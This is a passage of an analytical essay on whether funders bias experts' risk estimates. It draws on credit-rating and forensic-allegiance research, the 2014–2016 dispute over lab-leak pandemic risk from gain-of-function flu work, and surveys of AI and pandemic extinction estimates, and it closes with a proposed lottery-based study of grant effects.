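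Room for discretion also mattered. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often departed from its main model in ways that made the AAA tranche larger. The agency made the largest adjustments to the deals for which the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, and deals with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades. If the adjustments had reflected good information that the model lacked, those deals should have performed better.

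Issuers could also get inflated ratings without any agency changing its judgment, by shopping among several agencies and using the highest rating. Suppose two agencies each wrongly give AAA to one bad deal in five, and their mistakes are independent. Both would be wrong about only one bad deal in 25, so tranches with two AAA ratings should be safer. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. Shopping alone doesn't explain this. Agencies may have relaxed their standards to match a competitor, although issuers may also have sought a second rating for deals that investors already doubted.

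Bias only partly explains the ratings' failure. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found signs that S&P's ratings were somewhat inflated, but named overreliance on statistical models as one of the main causes. The models didn't allow for a downturn that would hit borrowers everywhere at once. An agency with no stake in the outcome could have made the same mistake with the same models. This complicates the idea that data protect an estimate, because the agencies had large amounts of data, but none about a downturn of that kind.

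### From assigned sides to research grants

A psychologist working for the prosecution knows which risk score would help its case, and a debater knows which side they are arguing. Grants for research on catastrophic risk usually don't state a side, and it is often unclear whether a donor or an AI company would prefer a high estimate or a low one. If the experts they pay make different guesses about this preference, the resulting shifts in their estimates will partly cancel out.

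In other respects the experiments may understate a real funder's influence. Murrie and Boccaccini's team pointed out that their experts spent 15 minutes with the lawyer, whereas real experts may deal with one for months. A researcher can depend on the same foundation for a decade and make friends there. Neither experiment followed people for long, so it's uncertain whether allegiance keeps growing over such a period or levels off early.

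The study cannot show how many experts shifted, because each worked for only one side and nobody can say what score the same person would have given when working for the other. An average gap of 3 points could mean that everyone shifted a little or that half of them shifted by twice as much. The large overlap between the two sides' scores is consistent with either. Supporters of experts' independence often stress that many participants did not shift, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that Murrie himself said not every expert showed biased scoring. The researchers found no traits that identified the susceptible experts, though they could rule out a handful of extreme cases as the cause of the gap.

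The experts were no better at spotting this bias. Those who worked for public institutions thought private practitioners would be more vulnerable, and experienced evaluators attributed it to inexperience, but experience made no difference. A researcher's sincere assurance that a grant has not affected an estimate is therefore weak evidence, as is a critic's assurance that it has.

The experiments allow a rough guess at the size of the problem. In the earlier invented example, experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe have a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. Suppose that two sponsors with opposite wishes create a gap between their experts' estimates that is as large, in standard deviations, as the gap between the sides in the experiments, and that each sponsor causes half of it.

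| How the sponsor acts | Sponsor who wants a high estimate | Sponsor who wants a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts opinions as much as debating did (0.26) | 6% | 4% |
| Shifts opinions as much as the largest forensic effect (0.85) | 9% | 3% |
| Funds only the most or least worried fifth, and changes nobody's mind | 30% | 0.6% |

Allegiance among forecasters might not scale with their disagreement in this way, and a long relationship could produce a larger shift than an afternoon's work. But even the largest effect in the forensic experiment would move the typical estimate much less than deliberately choosing whom to fund. If the most worried fifth of forecasters were chosen and also shifted upwards by the amount seen in the forensic experiment, their typical estimate would rise from 30% to about 45%.

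## Rival estimates of a laboratory-caused pandemic

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. H5N1 kills about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't pass easily from person to person. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* recounts that Fouchier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Supporters say such experiments, often called gain-of-function research, help scientists prepare for pandemics, but critics worry that an infected laboratory worker could start one.

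In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or deadlier. Over the next six months, supporters and critics of the research used the same accident records to estimate the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic. Both sides published their calculations, so readers can see where the estimates diverged.

### The accident records

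American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must report accidents to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Cossins, in *Dude, Where's My SARS?*, they reported 639 accidental releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven workers became infected, four of them in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest level of containment. An average of 292 laboratories and about 10,000 people had access to the pathogens each year, for a seven-year total of 2,044 laboratory-years and about 70,000 person-years.

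Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, divided the BSL-3 infections by the laboratory-years:

4 / 2,044 = 0.2% per laboratory per year

They multiplied this by the chance that one infected worker sets off global spread, which ranged from 5% to 60% across models. This gave each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic.

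They also used records from a US government institute's own BSL-3 laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is an infection risk of about 1% per full-time worker per year, which implies a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker per year. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, the pandemic risk would be 0.5% to 6% a year, so the choice of records alone raises the estimate roughly fiftyfold.

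The article's estimated death toll contains an error. It assumes that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. That gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, but the article reports 2 million to 1.4 billion.

### Fouchier's arithmetic

Fouchier objected that these averages ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he noted that none of the eleven infections involved a virus. He started from a rate of less than 1 in 70,000 per person per year and reduced it step by step.

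| Step | Multiply by | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per person per year | – | No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | Under 1 in 70,000 |
| Better equipment, training, working in pairs | 0.1 | "I assume" | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccinated staff | 0.35 | Studies of flu vaccines in healthy adults | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drug after any exposure | 0.2 | Studies of the drug in people | 1 in 10 million |
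| Infected worker infects others | – | Range used by Lipsitch and Inglesby | 5–60% |
| Worker sheds less virus | 0.01 | An assumption, with studies cited in support | 0.05–0.6% |
| Quarantine | 0.01 | Survey of people's contacts; success assumed | 0.0005–0.006% |
| Virus less contagious than pandemic flu | 0.5 | Ferret experiments; he chose the size | 0.00025–0.003% |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so the highest figure in his range is

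10 × (1 / 10,000,000) × 0.003% = 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year

or once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

Fouchier took only the effects of the vaccine and the drug directly from measurements, and together they cut the risk 14-fold. The other four reductions are round numbers he chose. Together they cut the risk 200,000-fold, which is about four-fifths of the total reduction in powers of ten. Some of these numbers have partial support. For example, adults ordinarily meet about 100 people in five days, and a quarantined worker might meet only a partner. But there are no data on how reliably quarantine would begin in time.

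The starting rate is also too low. If the yearly chance of infection is p, the chance of seeing no infections in n person-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The records are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 70,000, three times Fouchier's limit. The 70,000 person-years also include work with bacteria or at other containment levels. Fouchier acknowledged that this denominator was too large but used it anyway. If, hypothetically, only a fifth of the person-years involved viruses at BSL-3, the limit would be fifteen times his.

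Multiplying the factors together causes a further problem, because it assumes that each precaution works equally well when another fails. Drug treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. By Fouchier's figures they jointly reduce the risk by a factor of 5 × 100 = 500. Suppose that one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, again an invented figure. The share of the risk that remains is then

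0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

so the two precautions reduce the risk about tenfold rather than 500-fold. A better drug or a stricter quarantine would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from exposures that nobody noticed. Fouchier thought such exposures unlikely because his laboratory monitors its equipment electronically.

### How far apart they were

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a pandemic, while Fouchier estimated the chance that a worker becomes infected and passes the virus on, which could lead to only one more case. Their estimates differ by a factor of between 30 million and 40 million, whether one compares the low ends of their ranges or the high ends.

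A pandemic can't start without onward transmission, so Fouchier's implied chance of a pandemic is no higher than his published figure, and the disagreement could be even wider. But it may not be much wider, because the 5–60% he started from was Lipsitch and Inglesby's chance of global spread, which he treated as the chance of infecting anyone at all.

### The replies

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), called the tenfold reduction for better safety arbitrary, though they agreed a risk assessment should give such measures some credit. They also accused Fouchier of counting some precautions twice, because many of the workers in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment. From clinical data they estimated that drugs and vaccination make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100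 times, and only if somebody detects the infection early. They cited a review of laboratory infections in which most had no identifiable cause.

Precautions inside a laboratory also don't help if the virus leaves by mistake. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent out material they wrongly believed to be harmless or uncontaminated, so the recipients had no reason to take special care.

One can test how much these objections matter by giving each side part of what it wants. Suppose that Fouchier's laboratory really is ten times safer than average, that drugs and vaccines make an infected worker eight times less infectious, and that quarantine adds nothing. The yearly chance of a pandemic is then

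0.2% × 1/10 × (5% to 60%) × 1/8 = 0.00013% to 0.0015%

This estimate is 80 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's and 500,000 times higher than Fouchier's. His conclusion depends heavily on the two 100-fold reductions and the low starting rate.

Lipsitch and Inglesby added that when a model gives an extremely small probability, the chance that the model is wrong can matter more than the probability it gives. If Fouchier's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the true risk in that case is 0.01% a year, the overall risk is at least 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure.

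Their most interesting objection was that Fouchier's defense of the experiments' safety weakened the case for doing them. Fouchier argued that his viruses had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well among people. But scientists had justified the experiments partly by saying that transmission in ferrets helps predict which viruses threaten people. The less ferrets resemble people, the safer the experiments are, but the less they reveal about the next pandemic. Fouchier answered that an imperfect animal model can still teach basic biology. That is reasonable, but it is a more modest benefit than warning of the next pandemic.

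Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, took a different approach and considered many laboratories over many years. If each has a yearly chance P of an infection that escapes into the community, the chance of at least one escape from n laboratories in y years is

1 − (1 − P)^(n × y)

Over ten years, 30 laboratories would have a 45% chance of at least one infection at the CDC rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, and a 0.03% chance at Fouchier's rate of one in a million. Klotz then assumed that an escape has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. Even at Fouchier's rate, this gives an expected 14 deaths per laboratory per year, which Klotz said no ethics board would accept in a study of human subjects.

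But Klotz used only part of Fouchier's estimate, and put the chance of onward transmission at 10%. With Fouchier's own upper figure of 0.003%, the expected toll falls to about 0.004 deaths per laboratory per year. In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) complained that Klotz gave no reason for the 10%. He also said that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, not 30, but that doesn't affect the toll per laboratory.

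In the same reply, Fouchier agreed with Lipsitch and Inglesby that the tenfold reduction was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety equipment could not stop somebody from deliberately removing a virus from the laboratory. He did not publish a revised figure.

### The Gryphon analysis

The government also commissioned its own assessment, for which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The NIH had funded much of the paused research, so it had an interest in the result, although it is hard to say which result would have suited it while the government was reconsidering its policy.

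According to Undark, the finished report's main absolute estimates were that American flu and coronavirus laboratories could expect one accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, and that each infection would have about a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. Together, these figures imply one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years.

The figures are less certain than they look. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, quotes a draft in which Gryphon's team said it knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years. To get an absolute figure, the team assumed three unreported infections. Klotz doubted that there had been none, since mild flu is easy to miss or to blame on a colleague's child.

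Klotz also used the draft's numbers to estimate the risk from altered bird flu in a more secure laboratory:

(3 / 2,000) × 0.03 × 0.004 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

The 0.03 allows for better containment, and the 0.004 is the chance that an infection becomes a pandemic. The result, about 1 in 5.6 million, is 560 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate and 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's highest. Klotz thought the 0.004 was about 50 times too low, but even without correcting it he got 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year, close to his earlier 14. The agreement is a coincidence, because the new infection rate was 45 times higher than the old one and the new chance of a pandemic was 25 times lower.

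Gryphon's team distrusted the absolute figures. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told a National Academies meeting that his team had found almost no data on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories and had borrowed figures from other industries. The lack of data "prevented a rigorous assessment of absolute risk". He had more confidence in comparisons between viruses, because an unknown accident rate cancels out when it applies to both. For example, if an altered flu virus is two to three times as likely as the original to escape local control, and would kill ten times as many people, it is 20 to 30 times as risky whatever the accident rate. But the comparison can't show whether the risk is acceptable, because 30 times a very small risk may still be small.

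Both sides criticised the analysis when the government's biosecurity advisers discussed it in January 2016, according to the minutes in NSABB (2016). Inglesby said it overstated the benefits of the research by relying on the opinions of the research's proponents. Fouchier said it ignored laboratories' extra safety measures and that its estimate of absolute risk was hypothetical. Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech warned that treating related events as independent could overstate or understate the risk.

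Inglesby's complaint had some basis. The people who do an experiment are the easiest to find and ask about its benefits. Gryphon had interviewed researchers about the benefits, but few of those who used only safer alternatives responded to its requests.

### Funding or prior belief

Fouchier had the most obvious stake, because a high estimate could have ended his own experiments. He declared funding for them from the European Union and the NIH, as well as a patent on a related technique.

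His critics had commitments too. Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimate in an article supporting the funding pause, and said they already considered the balance of risk and benefit of making bird flu more transmissible "evidently unfavorable". According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*, Lipsitch said in January 2015, the month of their reply to Fouchier, that research on potential pandemic pathogens should stop altogether. Klotz worked for an arms control group, and his letter called for an indefinite pause on the research outside a few specially secured laboratories.

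Every estimate matched its author's position, and the method allowed plenty of discretion. Fouchier's calculation has six reductions. Shading each by a factor of three, which would be hard to notice in any one of them, would change the final answer by a factor of 3⁶ = 729. The critics used discretion as well. Lipsitch and Inglesby left special precautions out of their main calculation, in effect assuming that these made no difference, although they acknowledged that this might overstate the risk.

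But prior belief explains the match just as well as funding does, because these scientists chose their own sides, unlike the experts in the allegiance experiments. A virologist whose laboratory has gone years without an infection may sincerely think it safe, while an epidemiologist who studies how outbreaks grow may be sincerely alarmed by a single case.

The source of the money is a particularly poor explanation here, because the NIH funded both Lipsitch, whose estimate was very high, and Fouchier, whose estimate was very low. But only Fouchier stood to lose his experiments if the higher estimate prevailed.

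The best evidence that incentives mattered is the change in how Fouchier described his virus. In 2011, when the virus's danger made his discovery important, he called it one of the most dangerous imaginable. By 2015 that danger had become a threat to the research, and he stressed that the virus would probably spread poorly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby said they could find no new data that explained the change. But the 2011 description was a remark to a reporter, not a considered estimate, and Fouchier may later have been correcting an exaggeration. The example also involves only one scientist, so it can't show how common such changes are.

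### Later estimates and policy

The NIH resumed funding in 2017 under new rules that require officials to review a risk-benefit analysis of each proposed experiment. Officials conduct these reviews in private. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish them before the work begins.

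Estimates have not converged. By 2022 Klotz, using accident reports obtained under freedom of information law, put the chance that laboratories like Fouchier's start a pandemic within five years at 2.37%, or about 0.5% a year. Casagrande still thought there were too few data for any such figure. With funding from Open Philanthropy, his team had begun watching people work in clinics and simulators to measure how often they spill things or skip a safety step. A funder worried about pandemics might welcome a high error rate, but other researchers can check the result by repeating the observations, which they can't do with an assumed factor of 100.

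In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a replacement policy. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *High Risk Research* (2026) that research on modified pathogens had advanced knowledge of how they infect people and spread. It also urged the US health department to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks.

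## Whether estimates of AI and pandemic extinction differ by funder

If funders influence estimates of extinction risk, people paid by donors worried about extinction should give higher numbers than equally knowledgeable people paid by someone else. This is hard to check because the main expert surveys group people by profession or employer rather than by funder, and a university researcher may have a grant from Coefficient Giving or from Google. The available evidence is therefore limited to comparisons between groups that probably have different sources of income, and a few studies whose funder was openly worried about extinction.

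### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 1,580 respondents to the 2024 survey. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", Alexander reports, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

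This sounds like a jump, because news stories about the 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. It may not be one. In 2023 AI Impacts assigned each respondent at random to one of three versions of the question:

| What might cause extinction or severe disempowerment | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

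Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the risk at 10% or more. One wording had therefore already produced "over half" a year before the 2024 figure, so whether researchers grew more worried depends on which wording that figure comes from.

The medians are also inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second version should not have a higher probability than the first, yet its median was twice as high. People tend to answer in round numbers, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, changing a few words moved the median from 5% to 10%, as far as the largest effect in the forensic experiment would move it, and no sponsor was involved. Wording affects dates even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario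 Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for machines taking over human work differed by more than 69 years between two descriptions of roughly the same event.

All three versions of the question cover more than extinction. AI Impacts wanted to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about outcomes other than extinction. A headline that gives 5% as the chance of everyone dying therefore probably overstates what the respondents meant.

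### The survey's funders

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and Grace herself worries about AI. Several researchers in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* thought the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm, and some suspected that effective altruism, the funders' movement, had influenced its questions.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task. This assumption inflates estimates, because a researcher who sees a 50% chance of such a machine ever existing, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, would answer 10% instead of the overall risk of 5%. But the three versions above don't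 make this assumption, and their medians were no lower than the median for the question that did.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted answering the survey because its questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. That is a good reason to doubt that the answers are careful estimates, but a weaker reason to think they are too high, since someone who can't picture the mechanism might as easily write 0% as 5%.

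Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left the main AI ethics conferences out of its survey. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore survey invitations, as she had, while people "keen to have their voices heard" reply.

Grace told Scientific American that she could do little about the complaint that she and her colleagues are effective altruists, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction. On the question of money, she says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, about 2,000 of whom received $50 each. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on getting unworried people to answer and then bias the results towards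 worry.

The second argument is good, because an organiser who wanted an alarming result could have saved the money and heard mainly from enthusiasts. The first is weaker. Funding may have been easy to find partly because the funders liked the findings, and nobody knows how easy it would have been to find if the median had been 0.1%.

The survey's design is better evidence about possible bias than its organiser's motives are. AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses in 2023, of which 18,459 worked. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15% among working addresses. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction.

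That leaves the 85% who never started. Suppose that 40% of respondents gave at least 10%, and that researchers with this view were three times as likely to respond as the rest. The share among all researchers would then be

(0.40 / 3) / (0.40 / 3 + 0.60) = 0.18

or 18%, less than half what the survey found. It would still be nearly one AI researcher in five.

A check in Grace's survey makes so large a distortion less likely. Among respondents who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have responded because of a commitment to AI safety. Only about a tenth of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. Participation also varied for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond and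 gave higher probabilities when they did, which would make the survey's result too low.

In 2022 Grace informally tested whether a sponsor's name affected responses to her survey. She sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, and some with no logo. The response rate to the first invitation was 8–9% for every version. She says this was not a careful experiment, and similar response rates don't rule out an effect on the estimates. The logo of an organization known for warning about AI could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of unworried ones, which would raise the estimates without changing the response rate. Comparing the answers given under each logo would test this more directly.

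### Company researchers and academics

Industry researchers should give higher estimates than academics if AI companies encourage their staff to exaggerate danger, and lower estimates if companies encourage complacency. According to AI Impacts, both groups had a median of at least 5% in the 2023 survey, so concern isn't limited to one of them. The groups could still differ, for example with medians of 5% in universities and 10% in companies.

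*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so the two groups disagreed more about how fast AI would advance than about whether automating AI research was a serious risk.

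A belief in explosive growth suits a company looking for investors. Company researchers may also know more, since they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen, and 17 of the 25 interviewees expected advanced systems to be kept increasingly for internal use. People who expect rapid progress may also be keener to join a company pursuing it. Twenty-five interviews can't separate these explanations, and the interviewers asked about speed and danger in general, not the probability of extinction.

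Opinions seem to follow the employer somewhat more clearly where the employer's interest is plain. Tech Brew (2025) describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what data companies should be allowed to train their models on. Of those in industry, 25% would allow any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more inclined to require the creator's explicit permission. The gap is small, and AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at only 4%, so the gap may reflect who replied more than where they work. An employee can also easily work out that free training data benefits the company, but not whether the company would benefit more from a 5% or a 20% estimate of extinction risk.

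Larger studies of experts often include too few company employees to show whether estimates differ by funder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Of the 227 participants counted by type of organisation, 102 worked at universities and 9 at companies developing the most advanced AI. If five of those nine gave a high estimate, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all such employees would run from 21% to 86%. Nearly all the participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so their answers are a poor guide to the views of people who considered the subject and decided it wasn't worth their time.

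### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 that produced estimates for both AI and pandemics, which Karger and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear war. They gave probabilities for events by 2100, debated them for months, and revised their answers. Catastrophe was defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

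| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Subject experts' median | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogen catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% | 4 |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

Superforecasters and experts gave fairly similar probabilities for a catastrophic engineered pandemic, but their estimates of extinction from one differed by a factor of 100. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to kill everyone. For engineered pandemics, the result is about 1% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. For AI, the figures are much closer, at 18% and 25%.

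So nearly all of the disagreement about engineered pathogens is about how likely a disaster is to lead to extinction, for which there are no records. This is what one would expect if data constrain estimates. Funding could explain why the two groups differ where data are lacking, but so could training or temperament, equally well.

Expertise could explain why the experts' estimates differ from the forecasters'. A virologist may know of ways for a pathogen to reach isolated communities that would not occur to a forecaster whose experience is mostly in elections and wars. Self-selection is another possible explanation, since people who think a pathogen could end humanity have a strong reason to work in biosecurity. The experts were also divided among several subjects, so each of their medians is based on a few dozen people at most.

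Open Philanthropy, a donor worried about extinction risks, helped pay for the tournament. People with excellent forecasting records put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 in 10,000, and the study reported their estimate beside the experts' 1 in 100. This is evidence against the suspicion that such donors bury low estimates or pay only for high ones, and there are few similar cases in tobacco companies' files.

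This doesn't remove the other reasons to suspect a funding effect. The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, and some of them may well have depended for their living on people being alarmed about AI or pathogens, which the superforecasters didn't. A donor could also publish one embarrassing comparison while making most of its grants to people who give the higher estimates. And a foundation that bases its grants on risk estimates benefits from accurate ones, so its support for the tournament is less surprising than it first seems.

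The wording of a question could also affect these estimates. Karger and colleagues asked a separate group of people about extinction in two ways. Some answered in the usual format, while others saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts notes that the second set of estimates was nearly a million times lower. Dividing an estimate of 5% by a million gives 1 in 20 million.

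Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers are inflated to this degree. She argues that someone who thought the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that researchers who have thought hard about AI's effects give similar or slightly higher probabilities than those who haven't, and that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once. But the effect is far larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters on AI, so anyone comparing two groups needs to be sure that both answered the same question in the same form.

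### Whose forecasts have held up

Forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to compare with events, unlike forecasts of extinction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made this comparison for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that it would have been fairly accurate to expect the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months.

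The people with the largest financial stake in rapid progress were thus among the most accurate about it. They may have had an advantage from seeing their companies' unreleased results. Still, a reader who had heavily discounted their forecasts because of who paid them would have been further from the truth. Todd has a small stake in the result because he scored his own forecasts along with the others, but he found that he too had underestimated progress.

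His comparison weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts on extinction, because a group that underestimates how quickly AI improves may also underestimate what it could do. But the comparison doesn't reverse the case, since superforecasters might be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that extinction is hard to bring about. Their slow forecasts for AI also have little bearing on their estimates for engineered pathogens, where the gap with the experts was much larger.

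The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly. In 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. This estimate concerns AI's importance, and someone could agree with it while thinking extinction absurd. The same review warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract those most optimistic about the field's potential, which could make forecasts of AI's power too high even if no one intended to cause alarm.

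### High estimates without a grant

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a meeting on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. AI researchers gave 5% in 2023, so the odds in the newer survey are about six times as high, a gap that critics of the field's donors might have predicted.

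But another group gave still higher estimates without being paid. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a discussion of AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the range of 40–60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The organisers had adapted their question from one in the 2023 survey of researchers, where the mean answer was 16.2%. Taking the midpoint of the range, the audience's median odds were 19 times those of the AI researchers.

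| Who answered | How they came to answer | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Recruited for their record on other questions | 0.38% (extinction only) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Recruited for their knowledge | 3% (extinction only) |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Invited because of their papers | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and related fields, 2026 | Attending a meeting on existential risk | 25% |
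| Audience at a Harvard event | Chose to attend | 40–60% |

The medians are higher in samples where the subject was a bigger reason for people to take part. Some of the Harvard audience may have had jobs or fellowships in AI safety, but most people don't need a grant to attend a public event. Self-selection can evidently produce very high estimates without a funder.

The other explanations are hard to dismiss. The Harvard organisers added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine AI that nobody was trying to control. They also had respondents choose from ranges, whereas the AI researchers typed in a number. The two surveys were more than two years apart, and AI improved a great deal in that time. The leaders' survey was also done at a different time from the researchers', and it includes only people who agreed to make their answers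 public. So the table can't show that attending an event, or running a safety organisation, goes with any particular increase in worry.

Estimates over time give slightly better evidence about the effect of funding. AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while donors' spending on AI safety grew enormously. If that money had persuaded the profession at large, the median should have risen. But most AI researchers never receive any of it, so a flat median is compatible with a strong effect on the few who do.

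### A direct test

None of these surveys or tournaments recorded the same people's beliefs before and after a particular funder began paying them. The Harvard study has the closest design, because its organisers questioned the audience before and after the event. A study of funding would need to question the same people before and after they received a grant.

It could work as follows:

1. Everyone who applies to a foundation for a grant on AI or pandemic risk gives probabilities for a fixed set of questions. An outside group collects the answers and never passes individual ones to the foundation.
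2. The foundation funds the best applications and rejects the worst. It decides by lottery among those in between.
3. The outside group asks the same questions, in the same words, one year and three years later.
4. Before looking at the answers, the researchers publish which direction they expect the foundation's money to push.

Because the lottery assigns grants at random, as the forensic experiment assigned its participants, a later gap between winners' and losers' estimates would be an effect of the grant. The researchers could also measure selection by comparing the applicants' first answers with those of specialists who had never applied.

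A study like this need not be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people. The debating experiment found a gap of about 0.26 standard deviations, which would require 232 people in each group. The largest forensic effect, 0.85, would require only 22. Knowing each person's earlier answer reduces these numbers considerably. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, the requirement would fall by a factor of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, to about 84 and 8. Several foundations might have to pool their applicants to find 168 borderline cases, but the field now has enough money for that.

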